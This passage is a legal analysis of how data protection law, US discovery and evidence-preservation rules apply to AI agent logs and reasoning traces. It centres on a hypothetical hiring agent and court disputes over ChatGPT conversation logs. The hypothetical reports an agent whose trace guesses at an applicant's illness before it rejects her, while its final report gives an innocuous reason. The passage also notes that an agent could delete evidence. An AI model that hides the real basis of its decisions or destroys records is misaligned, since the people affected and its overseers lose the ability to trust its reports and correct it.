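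The GDPR and the AI Act each make an exception for the other. The right to erasure does not apply where EU law requires the data to be kept, and the AI Act's duty to keep logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. This circularity seldom matters in practice, because the AI Act leaves most of a log's contents to the provider, who can usually design a log that satisfies both laws.

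A conflict remains for a readable trace like entry 6 if the broad wording of Article 26(6) of the AI Act covers traces that a deployer happens to store. The firm must then keep a guess about someone's health for six months. Article 17(3) of the GDPR would let it refuse an erasure request, but it would still lack an Article 9 exception. The firm could argue that the AI Act itself provides one, on grounds of substantial public interest. However, such a law must include specific safeguards for the people concerned, and the logging articles have none for sensitive data.

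The AI Act's own exception probably applies to that passage, so the firm could remove the guess, record the removal, and keep the rest. This reading is untested. A firm that never stored readable reasoning would not face the problem.

An applicant may want data kept rather than deleted. Entry 6, for example, might be Novak's best evidence of discrimination. Article 18 lets her demand that the firm restrict the data, which means keeping them but not using them for most purposes, if its processing was unlawful or if she needs them for a legal claim. She can't ask for this unless she knows the entry exists, so an access request should come before any request to erase. Once a dispute is expected, the firm may also have a duty to preserve the log, or be ordered to by a court, even if the log is due for deletion.

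Navaie argues that a single durable trace can help a company both answer access requests under data protection law and satisfy the AI Act. The trace would be a detailed event log of the agent's plan, its tool calls, the categories of data it accessed or produced, and where the data went. It would not need to include the full reasoning text.

### Changes under way in the EU

The EDPB and the European Commission are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, as the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* confirms. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in 2026 that a final version could come by the end of that year. The Commission has said it won't wait for changes to the legislation before issuing the guidelines, according to MLex's *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*.

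Those changes are in a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data and added wording on pseudonymisation. Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position.

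Two of the proposals matter for traces. The Commission wants a new Article 9 exception for sensitive data that remain in AI systems despite efforts to keep them out. This exception could help a firm that has stored a guess like entry 6, if a stored log counts as part of the system. White's account of the member states' version mentions AI training and biometric verification, which would be less help to a firm storing logs.

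The Commission would also let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. An applicant gathering evidence for a discrimination claim could then have to defend her motives, which she currently does not have to do under *FT v DW*. Turki reports in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage that a European Trade Union Institute study found the package would weaken workers' data rights.

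### How California compares

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives job applicants some similar rights, but only against for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $26.6 million. The Act might not cover a small haulage firm, which could still have to follow the state's four-year rule for employment records.

The results for access are similar. The Act's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone, and California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must disclose inferences they generate internally. Entry 6 would probably qualify if the firm kept it in readable form.

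The right to deletion is weaker than in Europe. It covers information that a business collected *from* the person, which includes Novak's CV but arguably not a guess the agent made about her. Businesses can also refuse when another law requires them to keep the data. For a hiring agent's log, the four-year rule would usually justify refusing.

Regulations on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that already use automated tools for significant decisions, including hiring. Those businesses must give notice beforehand and, on request, explain the logic and the outcome, though they need not reveal trade secrets. Applicants can opt out in some cases, but there is an exception for hiring tools that assess only a person's ability to do the job and do not unlawfully discriminate. Entry 6 could be evidence against an employer that relies on this exception. The rules apply only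 when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so, much as under Article 22, whether they apply depends largely on what the recruiter does after reading the agent's report.

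## Can an opponent in a lawsuit obtain the logs?

If Jana Novak sues the haulage firm in the United States, she can ask for more of the hiring agent's log than she could through a data protection access request, which covers only data about herself. Each side in a US lawsuit can demand anything relevant to the dispute, which could include the firm's instructions to the agent and the agent's treatment of other applicants. Federal judges have ordered OpenAI to hand over more than 100 million ChatGPT conversations, and an environmental group to disclose its expert witness's prompts. Those orders cover prompts, queries and outputs, so they apply to an agent's reasoning only by analogy, but the analogy is strong because the underlying rules don't depend on the type of document.

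### Relevance, proportionality and control

Suppose the firm is in California and rejects Novak, and she sues in federal court for disability discrimination. Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets her obtain nonprivileged information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case.

Relevance is usually easy to show. US disability law also protects people whom an employer wrongly believes to be impaired, so entry 6, the guess about cancer, would matter even if Novak has never been ill. The firm might object that a reasoning trace doesn't reliably show what drove the agent's decision. That objection is about how much the trace proves, and under Rule 26 material can be discoverable even if it isn't admissible at trial.

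To assess proportionality, a judge considers the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The log of Novak's own run is short, and only the firm and its suppliers have it, so these factors favour her. If she argued that the agent disadvantages everyone with a career gap, she would need logs for many other applicants. Cost and those applicants' privacy would then matter more.

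Rule 34 limits a request to material in the other party's "possession, custody, or control", which can include a log on a vendor's server. Federal courts in California find control where a party has a legal right to obtain the document, while those in New York also accept a practical ability to get it. Under either test, the firm controls a transcript that it can download from its account with the company hosting the agent. It probably doesn't control the model company's raw reasoning trace under either test, since customers of the largest model companies have no ordinary way to get it.

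Logs from employees' personal accounts are harder to obtain. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) points out that an employer may not control the retention settings of consumer AI tools or know what its staff submitted.

### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The largest dispute over AI logs is part of the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI systems, and other news organisations and authors brought similar claims. In May 2024 the news organisations asked for chat logs related to their content.

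OpenAI had tens of billions of logs and no easy way to search them. In a court brief, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses old conversations and, unless it unpacks them, can search them only by a few details, such as the date. The parties therefore agreed to use a sample. The news organisations first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI began to de-identify the sample by removing names, contact details and identifying numbers.

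In October 2025 the news organisations wanted the whole sample, while OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the relevant conversations. OpenAI proposed searching with keywords and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in the plaintiffs' works. It also proposed using classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type, to show how people used ChatGPT more generally without revealing the text. The news organisations estimated, in a figure quoted in the brief, that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were specifically relevant to their works. That would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

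Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling pre-trial disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Her order of 7 November 2025, excerpted on Law360, gave the company until 14 November or seven days after it finished de-identification. She cited a copyright case in which Anthropic had produced an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered to do so, but Wang declined to change her decision in December.

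Her reasoning on relevance depended partly on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Conversations that reproduce articles could support the plaintiffs' claims. Conversations about anything else, even a holiday, could also be relevant, because they could support the defence by showing that people use ChatGPT for other purposes.

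Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but found three safeguards sufficient: reducing the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, de-identifying them, and using a protective order to limit how the parties could use them.

De-identification was the most doubtful of these safeguards. OpenAI told the court that its process wasn't designed to remove private details that don't directly identify anyone, such as medical information or confidential source code. It also noted that in 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them. Removing Novak's name from the hiring log would still leave the guess about cancer.

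District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision in which an appeals court rejected an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations that had not first been limited to relevant ones. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, Stein distinguished that case because the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal, while ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their text to OpenAI, which undisputedly could lawfully keep it. He also found no authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

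The point about voluntary disclosure is less convincing for agent logs. Other applicants sent their CVs to an employer, perhaps without knowing that an agent would read them, and they did not volunteer what the agent guessed about them. A judge deciding whether Novak could see the logs about them would have good reason to give their privacy more weight.

Stein's ruling also doesn't oblige other judges to order production on this scale. A district judge reviewing this kind of order from a magistrate judge does not decide the question from scratch. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes Stein's conclusion that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Another judge could reasonably prefer a filtered search. In *Nichols v. Noom*, a 2021 case about a weight-loss app, a judge in the same district ordered the parties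 to use search terms to find the relevant chats.

The 20 million logs came from the consumer version of ChatGPT, but companies often run agents through a developer interface. According to OpenAI's brief, Wang told the parties in May 2025 to investigate the developer interface's logs using classifiers and other information that did not reveal the logs' content. A court might therefore start with such methods for agent logs held by a model company, though they would be less useful in a case like Novak's, where the wording of a single run matters.

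### A further 88 million conversations

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered a larger production of 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Those logs are more likely to contain copied text, which may explain why the plaintiffs wanted them.

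Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe the conversations as anonymous and "recently discovered". They report that the parties were still due to discuss privacy protections in a confidential settlement conference. In July the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

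OpenAI's offer of a sample may have weakened its position. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) suggests the company probably expected to control what the sample would reveal. A company that offers a sample of agent logs should first agree in writing on whether the other side will receive all of it or only the results of a search. It should also settle how to treat the agent's reasoning, since removing names from a CV is much easier than removing everything an agent inferred from it.

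### The New York Times's own AI logs

OpenAI also asked for logs from ChatExplorer, an internal tool that New York Times staff used to access OpenAI's models. It argued that the logs would contradict the newspaper's claims that those models harm journalism and do not transform the works they use. The Times objected, partly by invoking the reporters' privilege, which can protect journalists' confidential work. In September 2025 Wang refused to order the Times to hand over the logs. OpenAI's challenge to that decision was still pending in December 2025.

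OpenAI argued in its brief that the two outcomes were inconsistent because Wang had protected private information in a party's logs, but not the same sort of information in the logs of millions of people who had no part in the case and no chance to object. This is a serious objection, although the brief gives only OpenAI's account of the refusal.

Relevance is part of the answer. The copyright claims concern what OpenAI did with the plaintiffs' works, and the fair use defence depends partly on how people use ChatGPT in general. How one newspaper's employees used an internal tool is less relevant to either question. Similarly, suing the haulage firm would not entitle Novak to all of its AI logs. If another agent plans lorry routes, its reasoning is irrelevant to her claim.

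### An expert witness's prompts

A smaller case in Connecticut deals more directly with how an AI system influenced someone's work. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, is suing Shell-related companies over flood and storm risks at a fuel terminal in New Haven. The case was first titled *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, and the title now names Equilon, a Shell company.

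CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, as an expert witness. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o in a private Microsoft cloud environment to search documents the defendants had produced, and Oreskes read the ones the model identified. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) quotes her testimony that she used "AI as a sieve". The defendants wanted to see the prompts because a differently worded search could have given her different documents to read.

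On 18 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose "any artificial intelligence prompts and/or queries" that Oreskes or her team used in producing the report. Farrish treated the prompts as part of the expert's methodology, which the opposing side is entitled to examine. It appears to be the first federal decision of its kind, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026). The two sides' August 2024 agreement on expert materials didn't mention AI. The law firm Dechert now advises parties to cover AI explicitly in such agreements, because courts may not extend general wording to new uses of AI.

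The district court suspended the order on 3 June, according to the e-discovery association ACEDS. District Judge Vernon Oliver affirmed it in November, rejected all of CLF's objections, and added a second ground. Under Rule 26(a)(2)(B)(i), an expert's report must state the basis for each opinion. Oliver held that prompts used to choose which documents an expert reads are part of that basis. On that reasoning, a party should disclose the prompts with the report, without waiting for a request.

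Sources give different dates for the ruling. Minerva26's analysis lists signing dates of 6 and 11 November at the top but gives 20 November in its timeline. *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling* (Donovan, 2026) also gives 20 November. Both say CLF must comply by 18 December 2026.

CLF may have little to hand over. It told Shell in August 2025 that it had stored no experimental prompts, and Minerva26 notes that nobody kept a complete record of the prompts. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that CLF asked the court to suspend the May order, arguing that it could not disclose prompts that did not exist. A party can't produce text that nobody saved, but it may face consequences if it should have preserved that text.

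The decision's reasoning should also apply to agents. An agent asked to find relevant documents may write dozens of its own search queries and reject documents for reasons that appear only in its trace. The prompts mattered in the CLF case because they affected which documents Oreskes saw, even though Kaurov ran the searches. An agent's queries have the same effect, even if the expert never read the trace and says she therefore did not base her opinion on it. The case for disclosing the trace is slightly weaker, because the trace may not accurately explain why the agent chose some documents and left out others.

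Prompts can also reveal what someone wanted an expert report to conclude. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) describes an expert witness who used ChatGPT to write a report defending 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. The instruction in the title would be hard to deduce from a polished report.

Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) finds that how courts treat prompts depends less on the technology than on who created them, why, and under what terms of service. These questions are harder to answer for a reasoning trace, because a model wrote it. A court would probably have to consider who ran the agent and why.

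### Applying the tests to a reasoning trace

In the OpenAI dispute, "conversation" means a set of prompts and outputs. If Novak's lawyer used that definition, the firm could argue that her request didn't cover the agent's memory notes, tool calls or reasoning. A better request would name each layer of the log and specify the original files. A printed summary might omit the times and sequence, which show that the agent saved a rejection after its guess about cancer and before it wrote that it should ignore health.

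Rule 34 covers electronic data "stored in any medium", so it has no obvious exception for text written by a model. Where necessary, a party must translate the data into a reasonably usable form. The haulage firm could translate a log stored as JSON, but not an encrypted reasoning block. It would have to hand over the block as it is and identify the company that can read it.

| Part of the log | Likely holder | How Novak could ask for it | Main obstacle |
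|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool calls and final output | Haulage firm | Rule 34 request | Private details about other people |
| Reasoning summary, if switched on | Haulage firm | Rule 34 request | It may omit the guess about illness |
| Encrypted reasoning | Haulage firm | Rule 34 request | The firm can't read it |
| Raw reasoning trace | Model company | Rule 45 subpoena | Deletion, trade secrets and possibly communications law |
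| Copy with a monitoring vendor | Vendor | Rule 34 request to the firm, or a subpoena | The terms of the vendor's contract |

Rule 45 allows a party to subpoena someone outside the lawsuit, but the party must take reasonable steps to avoid placing an undue burden on them. A model company could object that its raw reasoning traces are trade secrets. The court could then cancel the subpoena. It could instead order disclosure under conditions if Novak showed a substantial need that she could not otherwise meet and ensured that the company received reasonable compensation. A request for one run from one application would be modest, but a request for thousands of raw traces would be harder to justify because a competitor might learn from them how the model works.

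The model company might also rely on the Stored Communications Act, which generally prevents certain online services from giving the contents of users' communications to private litigants. It isn't clear how far the Act covers exchanges with an AI model. If it applies, the firm's consent as the customer could allow the model company to disclose much of the material, and a court might order the firm to consent.

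By the time Novak sends a subpoena, the company may have deleted its copy. Rule 34 also allows a party to "test, or sample" electronic information, so she could ask the firm to rerun her application without the career gap, as it might to help explain its decision under the GDPR. The firm might object that it doesn't control the model, or that the supplier has since replaced it.

Lawsuits against model companies are more likely to produce the first major dispute over raw traces, because the defendant can't say that another company holds the reasoning or that it can't read it. In early December 2026, a US federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, confidential and ordered the release of the records with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler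 Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

The reported order concerns conversations, but in a case about whether a chatbot should have responded differently to signs of danger, the plaintiffs would have a strong argument that its reasoning is relevant too. The reasoning trace might contain a statement that the user seemed dangerous, even if the answer did not mention it. A court could address the company's concern about trade secrets by restricting who may read the trace, without excluding it from discovery.

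### Subpoenas and police warrants

People can also lose control of their chat logs without suing anyone. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) describes how prosecutors, lawyers and judges use chatbot histories in criminal and civil proceedings. It cites a Washington Post survey that identified at least 12 cases involving such histories in two years. The figure doesn't show how often police or litigants request them. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes the Post's description of chatbots as "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data".

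US police ordinarily use a search warrant to get the contents of someone's account from an online service. A judge must first find probable cause to believe that the account contains evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what the police may take. Police can often get basic account details with a subpoena, which is easier to obtain. By analogy, a warrant for an agent user's whole account could cover stored reasoning and everything the agent retrieved from mailboxes and files. A warrant limited to "messages" would leave more room to dispute whether it covers that material.

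Government agencies can also request logs in civil investigations. Before suing under federal disability law, Novak would normally have to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which can subpoena evidence relevant to the charge. If the commission asked early enough, it might get a copy of the log even if the original no longer existed by the time a lawsuit began.

Private litigants do not always obtain the logs. In June 2026 a New York state judge, Rhonda Fischer, blocked a subpoena for an OpenAI user's ChatGPT records (The Law Reporters, *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, 2026). Fischer ruled that the user had created the records as legal research and preparation for litigation, so they were protected work product.

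### How Germany compares

German civil procedure has no equivalent of US discovery. Section 142 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a court order a party or a third party to produce a document that one of the parties has referred to. The person asking must usually identify the document and explain which allegation it would support, and can't use the order to look for grounds for a claim. This is a serious obstacle for Novak, who wouldn't know that entry 6 exists. A request for every log of the firm's hiring agent would almost certainly fail.

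The EU Product Liability Directive gives claimants a broader right to evidence once they show that their claim is plausible. It covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it deals with harm such as injury, property damage and data loss, so it would not help someone who lost a job opportunity.

German equality law partly compensates for the lack of discovery. If Novak can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. The law also applies when an employer only assumes that someone has a disability. In *Meister* (C-415/10), a German case from 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right under EU equality law to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. It added that an employer's refusal to provide any information could help establish a presumption of discrimination.

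Novak's best route in Germany would therefore be an access request under the GDPR. If the firm had stored readable reasoning, she could obtain entry 6 and use it to shift the burden of proof. She would need to act quickly, because she would normally have only two months after receiving a rejection to claim compensation from the employer, and the firm could take a month to answer her request. She would receive only data about herself, so she usually could not obtain the logs of other applicants with career gaps, which could show whether the agent treated them the same way.

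## When must logs be preserved, and what follows if they are missing?

Novak can obtain the hiring agent's log only if somebody has kept it. US courts don't penalise a company merely for deleting old data, but they can penalise it for deleting evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. The most severe penalties require proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. EU law has no general rule of this kind, though in some claims about defective products a court will presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence. The decided cases concern emails, videos and chat messages, so they apply to reasoning traces only by analogy.

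### When the duty begins

In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant evidence once litigation is under way or reasonably foreseeable. That duty comes from case law. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which deals with lost electronic information, did not change that duty.

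The haulage firm doesn't have to expect a lawsuit every time its agent rejects an applicant. A letter from Novak's lawyer would trigger the duty to preserve its logs, and an email from Novak accusing the firm of rejecting her because of her health probably would too. The duty might also arise if a recruiter read entry 6, the guess about cancer, and asked the firm's lawyer whether it was a problem. If nobody had read entry 6, a court would be unlikely to hold that the firm should have foreseen a claim because of it.

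The duty to preserve evidence applies to both sides. In *Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld the dismissal of a former waitress's case because she had deliberately deleted text messages with co-workers. If Novak asks a chatbot whether she should sue, she should keep that conversation, even if she later argues that it is privileged.

Record-keeping laws can require an employer to start keeping the log earlier. Federal disability regulations require employers to keep for one year any hiring records they make. Once an applicant files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep all records relevant to the charge until the matter ends. California has a longer retention period of four years.

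Breaking one of these rules does not automatically lead to a sanction for lost evidence, but it can hurt a party in court, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal Judicature. If the firm knew about the rule it broke and usually followed it, a judge may infer that the violation was deliberate. If that rule exists to protect people like Novak, a judge may also conclude that the firm should have foreseen her claim.

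### Rule 37(e) step by step

Rule 37(e) took its present form in December 2015. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, a later article in the same journal, its drafters wanted courts to treat lost electronic evidence more consistently. A judge works through these questions:

1. Should the party have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable?
2. Is the information lost, with no copy elsewhere?
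3. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it?
4. Is it impossible to restore or replace the information through further discovery?
5. Did the loss prejudice the other party by making its case harder to prove or defend? If so, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm.
6. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information's use in the lawsuit? If so, the judge can presume that the information was unfavourable, give the jury an instruction to that effect, or decide the whole case against the party that lost it. These penalties do not require a separate finding of prejudice.

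The judge can act only if the answer to each of the first four questions is yes. Before 2015, several appeals courts let judges tell jurors to assume that evidence a party had lost through negligence was unfavorable to that party. For electronic information, judges can now give that instruction only if the party acted with intent.

The test for reasonable steps is objective, so good intentions are not enough. The committee that drafted the rule did not expect perfection and told courts to consider a party's resources and experience of litigation. In *Resendez v. Smith's Food & Drug Centers*, decided shortly before the new rule took effect, a supermarket had lost video evidence about a customer's fall, although it knew within ten days that she had hired a lawyer. The supermarket argued that employees do not always follow policy, which the judge called "a cavalier disregard" of its duties.

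A vendor's mistake may not excuse the loss either. Courts have sanctioned a party that stopped paying its data storage company, which then deleted the data. Law360's *Allianz Affiliate Hit With Sanctions Over Data Spoliation* reports that a New York federal court penalised an insurer after a software vendor accidentally deleted relevant data. The haulage firm should therefore ask its hosting company and monitoring vendor to stop deleting Novak's log. The firm has less responsibility for a raw reasoning trace that it has no right to obtain from the model company.

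Prejudice is hard to judge because nobody can read the missing log, and the rule doesn't assign the burden of proving prejudice to either side. K&L Gates suggests that courts may find prejudice more readily when generative AI material is missing, because such material can show how someone reached a decision when the final documents do not. This argument is even stronger for the hiring agent, whose final report gives only a respectable reason. To cure the harm, a judge could let Novak tell the jury about the deletion or bar the firm from claiming that its agent ignored her health.

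A court can find that a company intended to withhold evidence if it leaves automatic deletion on. Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours by default. After Epic Games and others sued over Google's app store, the company left employees to decide which chats to save. Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had meant to keep the chats out of the litigation, and told the jury in Epic's case that it could infer the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google.

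Suppose the haulage firm stores readable summaries of its agent's reasoning, and its software deletes them after 30 days. The table shows how a court might treat the loss of entry 6.

| What happened | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| Deletion on day 30, first complaint on day 42 | No sanction, unless the firm should have foreseen the claim earlier |
| Complaint on day 10, and the firm forgets to pause deletion | Measures to cure any prejudice |
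| Complaint on day 10, and the firm leaves deletion running so that the entry will disappear | Severe sanctions, possibly including judgment for Novak |
| Complaint on day 10, the firm's copy expires, but a vendor has another | No sanction, because the information is not lost |

The 30-day schedule is still a poor choice for a US employer. If the summary is a hiring record, deleting it after a month breaks the one-year federal rule even if nobody sues. The same schedule would be much easier to defend for an agent that plans lorry routes.

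### What a legal hold on an agent should cover

K&L Gates advises companies to find out which AI tools their employees use, including unapproved ones, and how long each tool keeps its data. Some tools record usage only in an audit log that the customer has to configure. A litigation hold notice should name the material to keep, such as prompts, outputs and metadata, because employees told to save "documents" may not think of chatbot histories.

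That advice concerns generative AI in general, but an agent can also change or delete evidence itself. A later run may overwrite the memory note about the manager wanting reliable cover, and an agent with access to the mailbox may delete Novak's emails. The firm should therefore save copies of the memory and standing instructions, record the model's version, and suspend the agent's permission to delete relevant material. It should also keep the encrypted reasoning blocks, even though it can't read them.

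Novak's lawyer could write to the model company too, but a company outside the lawsuit usually has no duty to preserve evidence just because someone asks. A subpoena would normally create that duty, but Novak ordinarily can't serve one until she has sued, and that may be too late.

### If nobody stored the reasoning

Rule 37(e) covers information that a party has lost. If the firm never turned on reasoning summaries, it had no readable reasoning to lose, and US law does not generally require a party to create evidence for its opponent. In the Connecticut case, by contrast, an expert's prompts existed in readable form and her team could have saved them, but, as Minerva26 noted, nobody kept a complete record.

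But the agent's reasoning did exist for a time on the model company's computers. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued the operators of TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films. The site's servers held details of users' requests in temporary memory, but the operators had not turned on logging. A magistrate judge held that these details were electronically stored information and ordered the operators to start saving them. She refused to penalise the operators for the data already lost, because they had believed in good faith that they did not have to keep it.

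By analogy, a court could order the haulage firm to turn on reasoning summaries for future runs. That might help if the agent were about to assess Novak again, but it would not recover entry 6. Turning summaries off just after receiving a complaint would be riskier than never having used them, because a judge could view the change as an attempt to avoid creating evidence, even though the rule on lost information might not apply to text the firm never received.

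### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

In January 2025, the news organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement complained that it was deleting ChatGPT's output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused their request for "wholesale preservation" (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025), but asked whether OpenAI could separate out or anonymise the data of users who had requested deletion. On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to erase.

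The lawyer Jones points out in *What Your Client Searches in AI Makes Headaches for Litigators* that the order covered deleted and temporary chats. OpenAI normally removed both within 30 days. OpenAI told customers that the order also affected ordinary use of its developer interface, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or developers with zero data retention. The order concerned output logs and did not mention reasoning traces.

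Several people who were not parties to the case objected. One ChatGPT user, Aidan Hunt, tried to intervene and compared the order to mass surveillance. Wang rejected the comparison because a private company was keeping the data for a lawsuit. The preservation order did not itself give the newspapers access to the data, and the 20 million conversations that OpenAI later had to produce came from an earlier period. But people who had deleted sensitive conversations still faced a risk of theft or disclosure that they had tried to avoid.

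District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using the model to infringe copyright. If so, the remaining chats would show less infringement than had occurred.

That reasoning would apply if a recruiter could choose which runs to delete, but not if all the agent's logs expired after the same period. Automatic deletion removes helpful and harmful logs alike, so a random sample of recent logs should be reasonably representative of the deleted ones if the agent hasn't changed.

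The broad order lasted less than five months. On 9 October 2025, Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the conversations it had already saved, and to preserve logs from certain accounts the news organisations had identified.

### The conflict with promises and European law

OpenAI promised in its policies to delete chats unless it had a legal duty to keep them, so the order probably did not make the company break that promise. But few users would have expected a dispute about newspaper articles to affect their deleted chats. A company that promises to delete agent logs after 30 days should mention legal holds in the same sentence.

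European users had a stronger objection. The GDPR lets a company refuse erasure when a legal duty requires it to keep the data, but the duty must come from EU or member-state law, and a New York judge's order does not. OpenAI could have relied on the separate exception for legal claims, which works for conversations likely to matter in the copyright case but is hard to apply to every deleted conversation about someone's health or marriage.

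Article 48 of the GDPR also restricts recognition of foreign court orders to transfer or disclose personal data, unless an international agreement supports them. Companies may still transfer data on other lawful grounds, including one for legal claims. The US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that a foreign law against disclosure doesn't stop an American court from ordering it. Judges weigh the interests of both countries, and a company can face penalties in either one.

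The conflict would be much smaller for the haulage firm. It could easily justify preserving the log of one applicant's run as necessary for a legal claim, but it would need much better reasons to preserve every applicant's log in case Novak later alleges a pattern.

### The later fight over OpenAI's logs

The dispute continued after the order. *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL* (Lidgett, 2026) reported in January that the parties were arguing about whether OpenAI had maintained its logs properly. In a letter quoted in MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*, the publishers alleged that OpenAI had compressed tens of billions of logs on 24 occasions since the Times sued, making them unsearchable. They also accused it of deleting millions of conversations despite orders to preserve them.

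On 9 July 2026 the news organisations filed a motion for sanctions against OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They claim that OpenAI already had de-identified, searchable collections of logs when it persuaded them and the court to accept a sample of 20 million. O'Brien and Noveck report that the motion relies partly on an OpenAI employee's testimony, which the plaintiffs say contradicts the company's earlier statements. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the reporters' request for comment.

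The news organisations want OpenAI to pay legal fees, among other sanctions, according to CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* (2026). In response, Wang told the parties to propose a timetable for their written arguments (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026).

Rule 37(e) applies differently to compressed and deleted logs. If OpenAI can restore a compressed log by unpacking it, a judge would be more likely to order the company to do so than to presume what the log contained. For deleted logs, OpenAI could argue that the millions of conversations it has produced are an adequate replacement. The news organisations could answer with Stein's point that people who delete conversations may differ from those who don't. If OpenAI disobeyed a court order, Rule 37(b) allows separate sanctions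 that don't depend on the steps in Rule 37(e).

### The Justice Department's "reliable account"

US prosecutors now have instructions to ask about AI records as well. On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for evaluating compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The quality of these programmes, which companies use to prevent and detect breaches of the law, can affect whether prosecutors charge a company and what settlement they offer.

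In the memo, Attorney General Todd Blanche tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI system did and what people did, including their instructions, decisions and warnings. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, gives the example of an agent that reprices a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight. The memo's sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

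Blanche says prosecutors should examine a company's choice to use zero data retention, asking whether it was reasonable given the risks of the particular use and whether the company kept other evidence. A firm that has this arrangement with its model provider would therefore have a good answer if it stored its own record of instructions, tool calls and approvals, but not if it turned off every log for an agent authorized to make payments.

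The memo "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular record-keeping procedure (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It doesn't make missing logs proof of a crime. Prosecutors must still prove the mental state that an offence requires, and weak controls alone will rarely prove it. But existing criminal law punishes people who destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet started.

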